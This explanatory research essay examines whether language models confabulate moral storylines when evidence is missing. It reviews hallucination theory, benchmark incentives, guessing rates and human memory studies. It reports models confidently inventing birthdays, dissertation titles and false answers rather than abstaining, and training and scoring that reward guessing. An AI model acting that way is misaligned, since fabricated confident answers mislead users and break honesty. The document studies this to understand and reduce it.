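# Do language models fill gaps in the evidence with morally satisfying stories?

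## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns from a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When someone asks a model about something it has no evidence for, it may reply "I don't know" or produce a made-up answer. Most engineers call these made-up answers hallucinations. Some researchers prefer the word confabulation, which means filling a gap with false or unsupported content, without intending to deceive.

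A good deal of human writing has heroes and villains and ends with the guilty punished or the endangered saved. One hypothesis is that language models fall back on these patterns when evidence runs out. If so, their confabulations would lean toward stories that are satisfying to read. Alternatively, most of their inventions may be dull, such as a wrong date or a cargo that never existed.

Suppose the only surviving record of a steamer is a line in a port register saying that she sank with forty people aboard. Someone gives the line to a model and asks what happened. The model might answer, "She left harbour in the evening with a cargo of coal and went down in heavy weather a few miles out." The model invented the departure time, the coal and the weather, but these details are neutral filler because they give nobody a moral role and resolve nothing.

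Or it might answer, "The owner had put off repairs to save money. When the hull gave way, the mate got every passenger into the boats, and the inquiry ruined the owner." This is a moral storyline, meaning invented content that casts someone as hero, villain, victim or rescuer, or gives people the outcome they seem to deserve. The answer also has moral closure, an ending in which wrongs are punished, virtue is rewarded or people in danger are saved. An answer can have a moral storyline without moral closure. If the mate drowned and the owner collected the insurance, for example, there would still be a hero and a villain.

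A third possible answer is an abstention: "The register records only the sinking and the number aboard. I don't know the cause, or whether anyone survived."

The register leaves an evidence gap, meaning that neither the supplied source nor what the model has learned settles the question. If the steamer had been the *Titanic*, the same bare line would leave no gap, because the model would already have learned what happened. The last term is narrativity, the degree to which a text reads as a story, with agents, a sequence of events and a setting. Neutral filler can be highly narrative even without a hero, for example when it recounts a departure, a storm and a sinking in order.

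### A word on loan from neurology

"Confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story. According to the philosophical paper *Stranger than Fiction*, people confabulate when they tell a story that the evidence does not support and sincerely believe it. The medical use began with Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished dream-like, spontaneous confabulations from "confabulation of embarrassment", which seems to cover a gap in memory, according to the short history in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued for using the word in computing. They reasoned that a hallucination in psychiatry is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing, whereas confabulation means producing wrong details without recognizing that they are wrong.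 They concede that the term is less familiar than "hallucination" and that any psychiatric metaphor risks making models sound human.

De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, argue that confabulating patients and language models are alike only in observable behaviour: a patient has a damaged memory inside a conscious mind, while a model has no memory of episodes to damage. Even for patients, gap-filling is one explanation among several. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists it beside a failure to monitor the output of memory and a disturbed sense of time. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that falsity does not belong in the definition of confabulation, since the same process can produce a true statement by luck. If the steamer really did have a brave mate, a model that had no way of knowing it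 would still have confabulated him. The wording "false or unsupported" allows for such cases.

Computer scientists use "confabulation" in two nearly opposite technical senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that it varies with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in a model's choice of words). Its example is a question about a cancer drug that a model answers correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for confident errors that no change of wording, instructions or sampling settings ever corrects. They would call the drug error a "semantic illusion", because the model contains the right answer and sometimes produces it.

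Neither sense describes the kind of story an answer tells. If a model answered the steamer question twenty times, it might give the mate a different name each time but always make the owner negligent. Only a broad definition covers both the arbitrary names and the consistent villain.

### Four claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together four claims, any of which could hold without the others:

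- Invented answers are more story-like than true ones.
- Invented content leans towards moral storylines, more than the facts of comparable cases do.
- The lean grows as evidence goes missing.
- Readers believe inventions of this kind more readily than dull ones.

Evidence that language models tell stories is easily mistaken for evidence that they tell morally satisfying ones. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier, a small model that scores from 0 to 1 how likely a passage is to be a story, and found that false answers scored higher than true ones. The score measures only story form, so a story in which a ship's mate saves the passengers and one in which the mate rows off without them can both score high.

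Models might also favor morally satisfying stories regardless of how much evidence they have. If a model adds a negligent owner as often when it has the complete inquiry report as when it has one line from a register, better sources will not fix the problem. Only experiments on people can show what readers believe. Readers might well prefer the version with the brave mate even if models hardly ever wrote it, in which case the danger would be real but would seldom arise.

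### Other explanations for a brave mate

If the answers about the steamer do turn out to be full of heroic mates, one possible explanation is a pull towards moral storylines. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *The Storyteller in the Model*. They suggest that models absorb the roles of protagonist and antagonist, and the movement from tension to resolution, from the human writing they learn from. They review other people's experiments and run none of their own. They also acknowledge a difficulty for their view, which is that preference training, the later stage that rewards a model for answers that people or other models rate highly, changes its behaviour so thoroughly that a habit in the finished model is hard to trace back to the original texts.

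A general tendency to tell stories could also produce heroic ship's mates. It would add characters, a sequence of events and an ending, but it wouldn't affect who comes out well, so the mate would take the last place in the boat about as often as he gave it up.

A positive tilt, meaning a lean towards hopeful or pleasant content, would produce a story in which all forty are saved, but probably not one with a negligent owner. There is direct evidence for such tilts. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one that varies in size with the language and framing of the prompt but persists. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models attribute more concern for others, and less malice and self-interest, to a whistleblower than people do. Such a model might supply the hero and leave out the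 villain, so a study that counted only heroes could not distinguish a positive tilt from a tendency to tell morally satisfying stories.

A pull towards threat and stereotype would work in the opposite direction. De Boer and her co-authors cite an analysis of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, in which 38% of the invented passages contained explicit harm; violence or death alone made up 19%. They attribute this to statistical regularities in the training data. Whisper transcribes sound, so the figure may not carry over to a chatbot, but it does show that machine inventions aren't always comforting. In the steamer case, a model under this pull would invent a drowning and perhaps a murderous crew, with no justice at the end.

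Plain copying is the alternative explanation that is hardest to distinguish from the hypothesis. Well-known shipwrecks have well-known heroes and culprits, and a model might simply reproduce what writing about shipwrecks usually contains. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews work from 2023 which found that models sometimes judge whether a statement follows from a text by whether the statement is familiar from training, rather than by the text itself. Testing a different subject can help distinguish the two explanations. Most writing about the closure of a canal lock is flat and administrative, so if a model also invents a hero for that, copying from texts on the same subject would explain little.

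### A direct test

A proper test would use real, fully documented sinkings that are obscure enough that no model has learned how they ended. The experimenters prepare two files on each sinking. The full file includes the cause, the crew's conduct and the outcome, while the cut file gives only the sinking and the number aboard. In each session, a model receives one file and the same question. Coders then split each answer into single claims, without knowing which file the writer had or whether the writer was a machine. They mark the claims that the file does not support, and record whether each of those gives someone a moral role or a deserved outcome. They also apply these rules to the documented endings. A group of people writes answers from the cut files too, because a person given one line of information may invent a brave ship's mate as readily as a model does.

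"Claim" has to cover interpretations as well as events. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports that models' errors in journalism tasks were mostly unsupported interpretations and characterisations, and seldom outright fabrication. If a file shows that the owner postponed a repair and the model calls the owner negligent, the model has made the owner a villain without inventing an event.

In a hypothetical example, a model receives 260 cut files, abstains on 60 and invents an ending for the other 200. Of those endings, 120 (60%) have moral closure. The documents show moral closure for 70 of the same 200 ships (35%), so the excess is 25 percentage points.

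| Accounts of the same 200 sinkings | With moral closure (illustrative) | Excess over the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Documented endings | 35% | – |
| Model with the full file | 38% | 3 points |
| Model with the cut file | 60% | 25 points |
| People with the cut file | 55% | 20 points |

The 25-point excess would support the claim of a moral lean, and the 22-point difference between the model's two rows would support the claim that the lean grows when evidence is missing. But the model is only five points from the people, so on these numbers models would share most of the lean with human writers. If the two sets of 200 endings were independent samples, the 95% interval around the 25-point excess would run from roughly 15 to 35 points. With only 20 endings in each set, the interval would include zero.

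Abstentions can distort the result. The 120 endings with moral closure are 60% of the inventions but only 46% of all answers, including abstentions, and a change of settings can greatly change how often a model guesses rather than declines. In *The Character of Confabulation*, a small model declined 69% of trivia questions with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them. A report of the test would therefore need to give moral closure both as a share of inventions and as a share of all answers.

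The documented endings are also an imperfect baseline. Many of the details we have about wrecks come from newspapers and memoirs, whose writers liked heroes too. If the 35% already includes some embellishment, the true excess is larger than 25 points. Official inquiries and press accounts could serve as separate baselines. If a model matched the press rate but exceeded the inquiry rate, that would strongly suggest it was copying the press's embellishments.

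The question itself can create the result. "Who was to blame, and who saved the passengers?" presupposes a culprit, a rescuer and survivors, and a cooperative answer will supply all three. People also supply details that a question implies. De Boer and colleagues mention eyewitnesses who remembered broken glass after being asked about cars that had "smashed" into each other. For models, a 2024 study of health questions found that the more strongly a question presupposed a claim, the more often models agreed with it, even when it was false; *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reviews that work. Even "What happened?" assumes that there is something to tell. A careful experiment would use several wordings, including at least one that invites the model to leave the matter open, and would report the results for each.

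### How well coders agree on heroes and villains

Blind coding is useful only to the extent that the coders agree. Researchers who study the news have some experience of labelling moral roles, and they usually measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Frermann, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions*, had coders read 428 articles on climate change and answer yes-or-no questions about whether each article contained someone who could alleviate the problem (a hero), someone responsible for it (a villain), or someone who suffers from it (a victim). Agreement between coders on whether a role was present was only 0.40, measured by alpha. When at least two coders found a role, they named exactly the same entity 41% of the time.

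Agreement was much higher under a later scheme. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (Otmakhova and Frermann, 2025) allowed one main character per role and sorted the characters into broad groups such as governments or activists. On 100 articles, four coders reached an alpha of 0.76 for heroes, 0.67 for villains and 0.81 for victims. Some of that gain probably comes from the easier task, since two coders who pick different ministers still agree on "government". Agreement drops again with finer categories. *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used 22 roles, from guardian and martyr to tyrant and scapegoat, in five languages. Alpha was 0.56 overall and ranged from 0.44 in Russian to 0.73 in Bulgarian.

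These schemes would need adapting for the steamer. None of them has a code for deserved outcomes. And if everyone who suffers counts as a victim, then even "all forty drowned" is a moral storyline, which is absurd for a shipwreck. A workable rule would count a storyline as moral only if it includes somebody's conduct, as in "all forty drowned because the owner had sold the lifeboats."

Coding errors that are equally common in every set of texts make a real difference look smaller. Suppose coders catch 90% of the endings with moral closure and wrongly mark 20% of the rest. An excess of 25 points then shows up as 25 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 17.5 points. Errors that depend on who wrote the text are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. A coder who recognises a chatbot's style and expects melodrama from it is effectively no longer blind to the source. Reducing every answer to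 a plain list of claims before coding would help.

Using a language model as the coder is cheap but risky for this question. In *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3* (2022), human coders had found 20 heroes, 20 victims and 17 villains in a collection of articles on fracking, while GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, named one of each in every article. The evaluation left out all the cases in which the humans had found nobody, so it didn't count the errors that would matter most here, where GPT-3 named a character and the humans found none. The six models that Otmakhova and Frermann tried did much worse than the human coders. The weakest two picked stereotypical heroes and villains, such as environmental activists and pollution, even though the articles rarely portrayed them that way.

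Those models are now at least two years old, and newer ones may well do better. But a February 2026 survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, still describes labelling by models as not always a reliable substitute for experts on narrative tasks. People should probably check at least a sample of the labels, including those for plenty of answers with no hero.

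### The nearest existing studies

No published study appears to have run the full test as of early December 2026. Two come close, from different sides.

Wu and Shi compared how a model and people explain an action when no motive is given. In their free-text experiment, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have misled customers, and either keeps quiet or reports it. An earlier study had collected explanations of his behavior from 201 people. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times in each of four conditions. A blinded language model coded both sets of answers. Its totals for the human answers correlated closely with the original researchers' totals (0.91), although agreement on totals is a weaker check than agreement on each answer.

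People named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3% of answers, depending on the condition, while the model did so in 0 to 1%. When Stephan reported the matter internally, 87% of the model's completions cited concern for others, against 49% of human answers. When he kept quiet, all of the model's completions cited self-interest, against 81% of human answers. The model's explanations divide somewhat neatly along moral lines, but they almost never cite malice, which fits a positive bias better than a tendency to cast people as villains.

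In the same experiment, adding one sentence that gave Stephan a grudge raised the model's share of hostile motives to between 55 and 93%, while adding a control sentence about moving an armchair left it between 0 and 7%. The study covers motives in a fictional office but not how stories end, and because the model has to complete a half-finished sentence, it can't decline to give a motive.

In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) built timelines for 156 little-known people from a largely unpublished archive of Black writing, masked one event at a time, and asked models to reconstruct it from the rest. To keep models from simply recalling the events, they searched the entire public training data of one model family, OLMo 2, and dropped documents and names that appeared there often. A guess counted as correct if an automatic measure rated it similar enough to the true event.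 The best model, GPT-5-chat, got 59.7% right with the prompt that suited it best. Across models, opinions and other inner states were the hardest to recover, at 24.9%, compared with 44.8% for biographical roles.

That scoring doesn't measure moral content. A wrong guess that makes someone a hero and a wrong guess that moves them to another town can both count as misses. But the archive records the true events, so coders could label the existing guesses for moral roles and deserved outcomes and compare them with those events.

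## Why does a model invent an answer, and what decides what it invents?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step with the longer text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

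Nothing in this procedure checks whether the answer is true. But a model does carry some information about its own reliability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its statements were accurate.

The procedure does favour coherent text. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, call models "coherence engines" because each new token has to fit the ones already there. In their example, a user tells a model that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. The model may reply with a fluent account of telescopes reshaping Aristotle's cosmology, although Aristotle died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born. They concede that current leading models are less likely to make this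 particular mistake.

### Counting accounts instead of shipwrecks

Only one line about the obscure steamer survives in the port register, and many answers fit it roughly equally well, so the model's probabilities depend mostly on how similar texts usually continue. Those texts record what people chose to write about, which can differ greatly from what usually happened.

Suppose that 100 ships sank and that 20 of the wrecks involved a dramatic rescue. Writers like rescues, so each of those 20 wrecks has 50 accounts, while each of the other 80 has 5. The training text then contains 1,000 accounts with a rescue (20 × 50) and 400 without one (80 × 5). A model that has learned only these proportions will describe a rescue 71% of the time (1,000 out of 1,400), although only 20% of the wrecks had one.

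In this made-up example, the model predicts accounts well but goes wrong because the question was about the wreck itself. A historian would probably put the steamer's chance of a rescue even lower than 20%, since a ship that left only one line in a register looks like one of the neglected 80.

The imbalance can grow as the model writes. Suppose an answer happens to begin with the mate lowering the boats, which occurs in 60% of the accounts with a rescue and 15% of those without. That leaves 600 matching accounts with a rescue and 60 without, so the chance of a rescue is now 91%.

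Sampling settings can add to the effect. Lowering the "temperature", a setting in many systems, makes likely tokens even more likely. If the choice between rescue and no rescue depends on a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds and raises a 71% chance of rescue to 86%. A program that always picks the most likely token will describe a rescue every time.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker lean, or a different one. In the training text, a line from a port register is mostly followed by more dry administrative prose, so a model that picks up on the style may continue with neutral filler such as a tonnage and a home port. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training data, and if the 50 accounts of a rescue are mostly reprints of one newspaper report, much of the imbalance disappears. The lean also depends on which outcome people write about most.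 Catastrophes attract newspaper coverage too, and if total losses got the most, the same model would invent endings in which everyone drowned.

### How many falsehoods the statistics predict

Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical argument about how often a model should produce falsehoods. It concerns the base model, meaning the model after it has learned to predict text but before any later training. They start from an easier task, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. Anyone with a good text generator could use its probabilities to make such judgements, so a model that can't separate valid statements from invalid ones will also generate invalid ones. In simplified notation, their result is:

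error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses to a question, and E is the number of plausible but wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text at one cut-off. Ordinary training tends to make δ small.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model misjudges 40% of statements about birthdays and δ is close to zero, it should give a false birthday at least 79% of the time.

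A simpler rule applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. Many facts about obscure shipwrecks appear in the training data once or never.

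This part of the theory assumes that every option is equally likely to be correct, so it can predict how many answers will be false but not whether they will lean towards heroes or villains. The invented answers in the paper's examples are all morally neutral. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Three chatbots asked for the title of his dissertation gave different, plausible titles on machine learning, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007 and placed at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT. None had the correct title or year. These inventions fit a typical computer scientist's career, much as the made-up rescue fits the pattern of shipwreck writing.

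A model can give a false answer even when there is no gap in the evidence. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. A related model that reasons step by step counts letters reliably.

Some researchers go further and argue that hallucination is inevitable. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, summarises a proof that every computable model must give wrong outputs on some computable question-answering task. The proof counts any departure from the single correct output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would usually count as one. Kalai and colleagues use a definition closer to the everyday meaning, under which hallucination is easy to avoid. A very limited chatbot that used only a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never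 hallucinate.

### How preference training can tilt the odds

Developers then put the base model through preference training, and a standard formula describes the ideal result:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula gives the probabilities that maximize expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model's old probabilities. The number β sets the size of that penalty, so a large β keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization, a widely used training method, on this formula in 2023.

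If raters give rescue stories a reward exactly β higher than other answers get, each rescue story becomes *e* (about 2.72) times as likely relative to the alternatives. The 1,000 rescue accounts then count as 2,718 against the same 400, and the model's chance of describing a rescue rises from 71% to 87%.

This shows how a lean could arise, but it doesn't establish that one does. If raters disliked unsupported drama by the same amount, the 71% would fall to 48% under the formula. Real training also only approximates the ideal result.

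Training could favour rescue stories even if raters have no particular fondness for rescues. According to Ackermann and Emanuilov, training rewards polished, complete answers and penalises hesitation. If rescue stories tend to be fuller and more confident than other answers about shipwrecks, they would earn more reward for those qualities. By the same formula, if a model would otherwise decline to answer 20% of the time, and raters score declining β lower than every other answer, the rate falls to 8%.

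There is some evidence that experts can prefer answers that are unsafe to rely on. Rigby and colleagues describe a study by Beaulieu (2025) in which physicians compared ChatGPT's and human doctors' replies to patients' questions about endometriosis. The physicians chose ChatGPT's reply as the most relevant in 63.3% of cases and gave it higher scores for empathy, averaging 3.91 against 2.76 for the doctors. At least one expert also rated 26.7% of ChatGPT's replies as potentially dangerous. The study covered medical answers, not stories about heroes or villains, but it suggests that a reward based on ratings can favour appealing answers with serious faults.

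Preference training can also make models more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But they also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterwards.

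### Why models guess instead of saying "I don't know"

Current models can abstain by writing "I don't know", and sometimes do, so we need to explain why they don't do it more often. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that the design of these models leaves them no option to abstain, because they always have to produce another token, but "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens.

Kalai and colleagues blame invented answers on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. For the same reason, a student should fill in every blank on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

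In a review of ten popular tests, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could rank an honest "I don't know" below a fairly good answer containing false statements. Developers compete on tests like these, so they have a reason to build models that guess.

They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*.

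| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 point (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 points (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −8.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of one point, a model should guess at 60% confidence. With a penalty of nine points, it should abstain.

How well penalties for wrong answers work depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. In the shipwreck example, a model that has learned from accounts assigns a 71% probability to a rescue. By that estimate, answering "they were rescued" would gain an average of 0.42 points under a one-point penalty. But only 20% of the wrecks had a rescue, so the answer would actually lose an average of 0.60 points. Repeated penalties during training might correct this overconfidence, but an instruction added afterwards would not. If heavily reported stories do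 distort a model's confidence, they may lead to inventions that a moderate penalty fails to stop.

### When a familiar name overrides the default

Research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests that one mechanism inside the model affects whether it answers or declines. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They looked for features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and changed some of them to see how the answer changed.

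The researchers found that the model declined to answer by default. Features associated with being unable to answer were active unless suppressed, and features associated with familiar people and things suppressed them. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name switched off the default and the model answered "basketball". It declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When they artificially activated the features for a known name, the model said that Batkin played chess.

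A model can recognise a person's name without being able to recall the facts it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he had not written. His name was apparently familiar enough to turn off the model's default of declining to answer, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

If newer models work in a similar way, they would be most likely to invent things about subjects they half know. A model might say it doesn't know about a steamer with an unfamiliar name, but tell a detailed story about one that shares its name with a famous liner. The mechanism affects whether the model answers, and the content has to come from something else. In the case of Michael Batkin, the model's invented answer was chess, which is morally neutral.

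### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy or were publicly available, added new ones and corrected unclear ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

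The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and abstentions. "Guessing rate" is a plainer name, although the rate also includes errors that a model learned from a false source and would repeat every time.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported guessing rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest effort setting. Three weeks earlier, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the older Gemini 4 Argon. The company's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, now also lists Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model.

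The page gives Fable a net score of 67, which is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. Fable answers 79% correctly, so it answers 12% wrongly. Its guessing rate is that 12% divided by the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, or about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). The missing figures for the other models come from a similar calculation.

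| Model and effort setting | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2 |

Fable guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it answers more questions correctly than the other models, so it gives fewer wrong answers overall than Opus. For someone asking about an obscure steamer, the guessing rate is probably more relevant than the total number of wrong answers, because almost every such question is one the model can't answer correctly.

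A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. The third-lowest rate on the results page, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B. All these figures measure only how often a model gives a wrong answer, and a factual question about tax law or a programming language gives a model little opportunity to invent a story with a hero.

### What raises abstention, and what it costs

Training can greatly change how often a model guesses. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose slightly. On the revised questions, the guessing rate rose again, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Because companies change many things between models, we can't tell from these comparisons which part of the training was responsible.

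More reasoning sometimes leads to more guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The small model in *The Character of Confabulation* showed the same pattern more strongly. This may be because extra reasoning gives a model more chances to find a plausible answer, whether or not it is true.

Instructions are less dependable. DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays after being asked to answer only if it knew. This test used one question and one older model, so it shows only that such an instruction can fail.

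Giving a model a source helps if the source contains the answer, but can lead to more wrong answers if it doesn't. In *Sufficient Context* (2025), Joren and colleagues at Google found that Gemma, one of the company's smaller models, answered about 10% of questions wrongly when it had no documents, and about 66% when it had documents that didn't contain enough information to answer. The steamer's line in the port register is this kind of source, because it is on the right subject but leaves out what happened.

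The main drawback of abstaining is that the model gives fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Argon with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, on the older set of questions. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 15%, while Astra answered 63% correctly and had a guessing rate of 51%. For every 1,000 questions, that works out to about 114 fewer wrong answers from Argon (75 against 189), but also 130 fewer correct ones (500 against 630).

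The two models' net scores were almost the same, at 42 and 43, because the benchmark adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Someone checking drug doses would probably prefer Argon, while someone looking for leads to verify might prefer Astra. Some of the difference in correct answers may come from Argon knowing less, so 130 probably overstates how many correct answers it lost by being cautious.

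The incentives have started to change since Kalai and colleagues surveyed the tests. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of a model's score and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. If the hallucination component is 100% minus the guessing rate, a model that knows half the answers would score higher by declining all the other questions than by guessing on all of them, unless every guess was right.

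If a model declined to answer more often, it would invent fewer answers of every kind, but a larger share of those it still invented could be moral stories. Suppose a model invents 100 endings for shipwrecks, 60 of them with moral closure, and a later version declines to answer in half of those cases. If it declines equally often with and without moral closure, 30 of the remaining 50 endings will have moral closure, which is still 60%. But if a familiar kind of story makes the model more confident, it might drop 30 of the 40 endings without moral closure and only 20 of the 60 with it. Then 40 of the remaining 50 endings, or 80%, would have moral closure.

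## Do people fill gaps in evidence with moral stories?

If language models tend towards stories with heroes and deserved endings, they may have learned this from human writing. For almost a century, psychologists have studied what people do when they half remember a story, hear patchy evidence or face a question they can't answer. Their experiments concern several different tendencies that are easy to confuse.

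Suppose people read an account of the steamer and retell it months later, after forgetting how it ended. A pull towards narrative coherence, meaning how well the parts of an account fit together, would lead them to add something that connects the remaining facts, such as a leak. A pull towards pleasantness would lead them to say that all forty people survived. A pull towards deserved outcomes would lead them to say that the negligent owner was ruined. It could also lead them to say that a cruel captain drowned, which is deserved but unpleasant. One invented detail can fit more than one pull. For example, an owner's negligence explains the sinking and makes his ruin deserved.

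### Retelling "The War of the Ghosts"

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the best-known experiments in *Remembering* (1932). He gave English readers a Native American folk tale called "The War of the Ghosts" and asked them to write it down from memory, then again after longer and longer delays. In the tale, a young man joins a war party travelling by canoe. During the fight his companions tell him that he is wounded, but he feels nothing and decides that they are ghosts. He goes home and tells his people what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

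The retellings grew shorter and more like English stories. Canoes became boats, and hunting seals became fishing. Some people turned the black thing into foam at the mouth, or into the man's departing soul. Bartlett called such changes rationalisation, because they replace something puzzling with something familiar. They are evidence that people tend to make stories more coherent. Foam at the mouth makes the death easier to understand, but it doesn't make it happier or more deserved.

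For decades nobody managed to repeat these results. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, describe several partial replications that failed, after which the researchers concluded that the original observations might not be replicable. Bergman and Roediger followed Bartlett's procedure more closely and did replicate his results. Their participants studied the same tale and wrote it down 15 minutes later and again after a week, and those who could still be reached did so once more after six months. People forgot much of the story, distortions made up a growing share of what they recalled, and after long delays they added material that was not in the tale.

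Timing may explain part of the earlier confusion. Ballard, who used poetry in 1913, and other researchers had found that repeated testing improves memory. In *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, Wheeler and Roediger compared this research with Bartlett's and traced the disagreement mainly to the interval between tests. People tend to recover details they missed before when tests follow one another quickly, but over the long intervals that Bartlett used, they forget, which leaves gaps in what they remember.

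People don't always fill gaps in the evidence. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) argues that later writers turned Bartlett's work into a claim that memory is inherently unreliable, which his experiments don't support. Bartlett gave several examples of impressively detailed and accurate recall.

Bartlett also ran retelling chains, in which each person passes on the version received from the one before. Researchers have since run such chains with language models too. *Bartlett revisited* used lists of related words to compare chains of people with one person's repeated recall. One person kept remembering about the same number of words from a list, while the number fell markedly along a chain. A chain therefore leaves more gaps than one person's memory does, though word lists can't show what kind of story would fill them.

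### How jurors build a story

Jurors at a trial hear evidence in the order witnesses testify, and nobody may have seen the critical event. The rules of evidence often keep out testimony about what the people involved felt and wanted. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors cope with these gaps by turning the evidence into a story, which they then compare with the verdicts the judge has told them they can choose from.

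According to this "story model", jurors know what a complete episode looks like. Something sets it off, someone forms a goal and acts on it, and consequences follow. If the witnesses describe a quarrel and a killing but not what the accused intended, a juror will notice that the goal is missing and infer one. This inference matters morally because intention can distinguish murder from self-defence.

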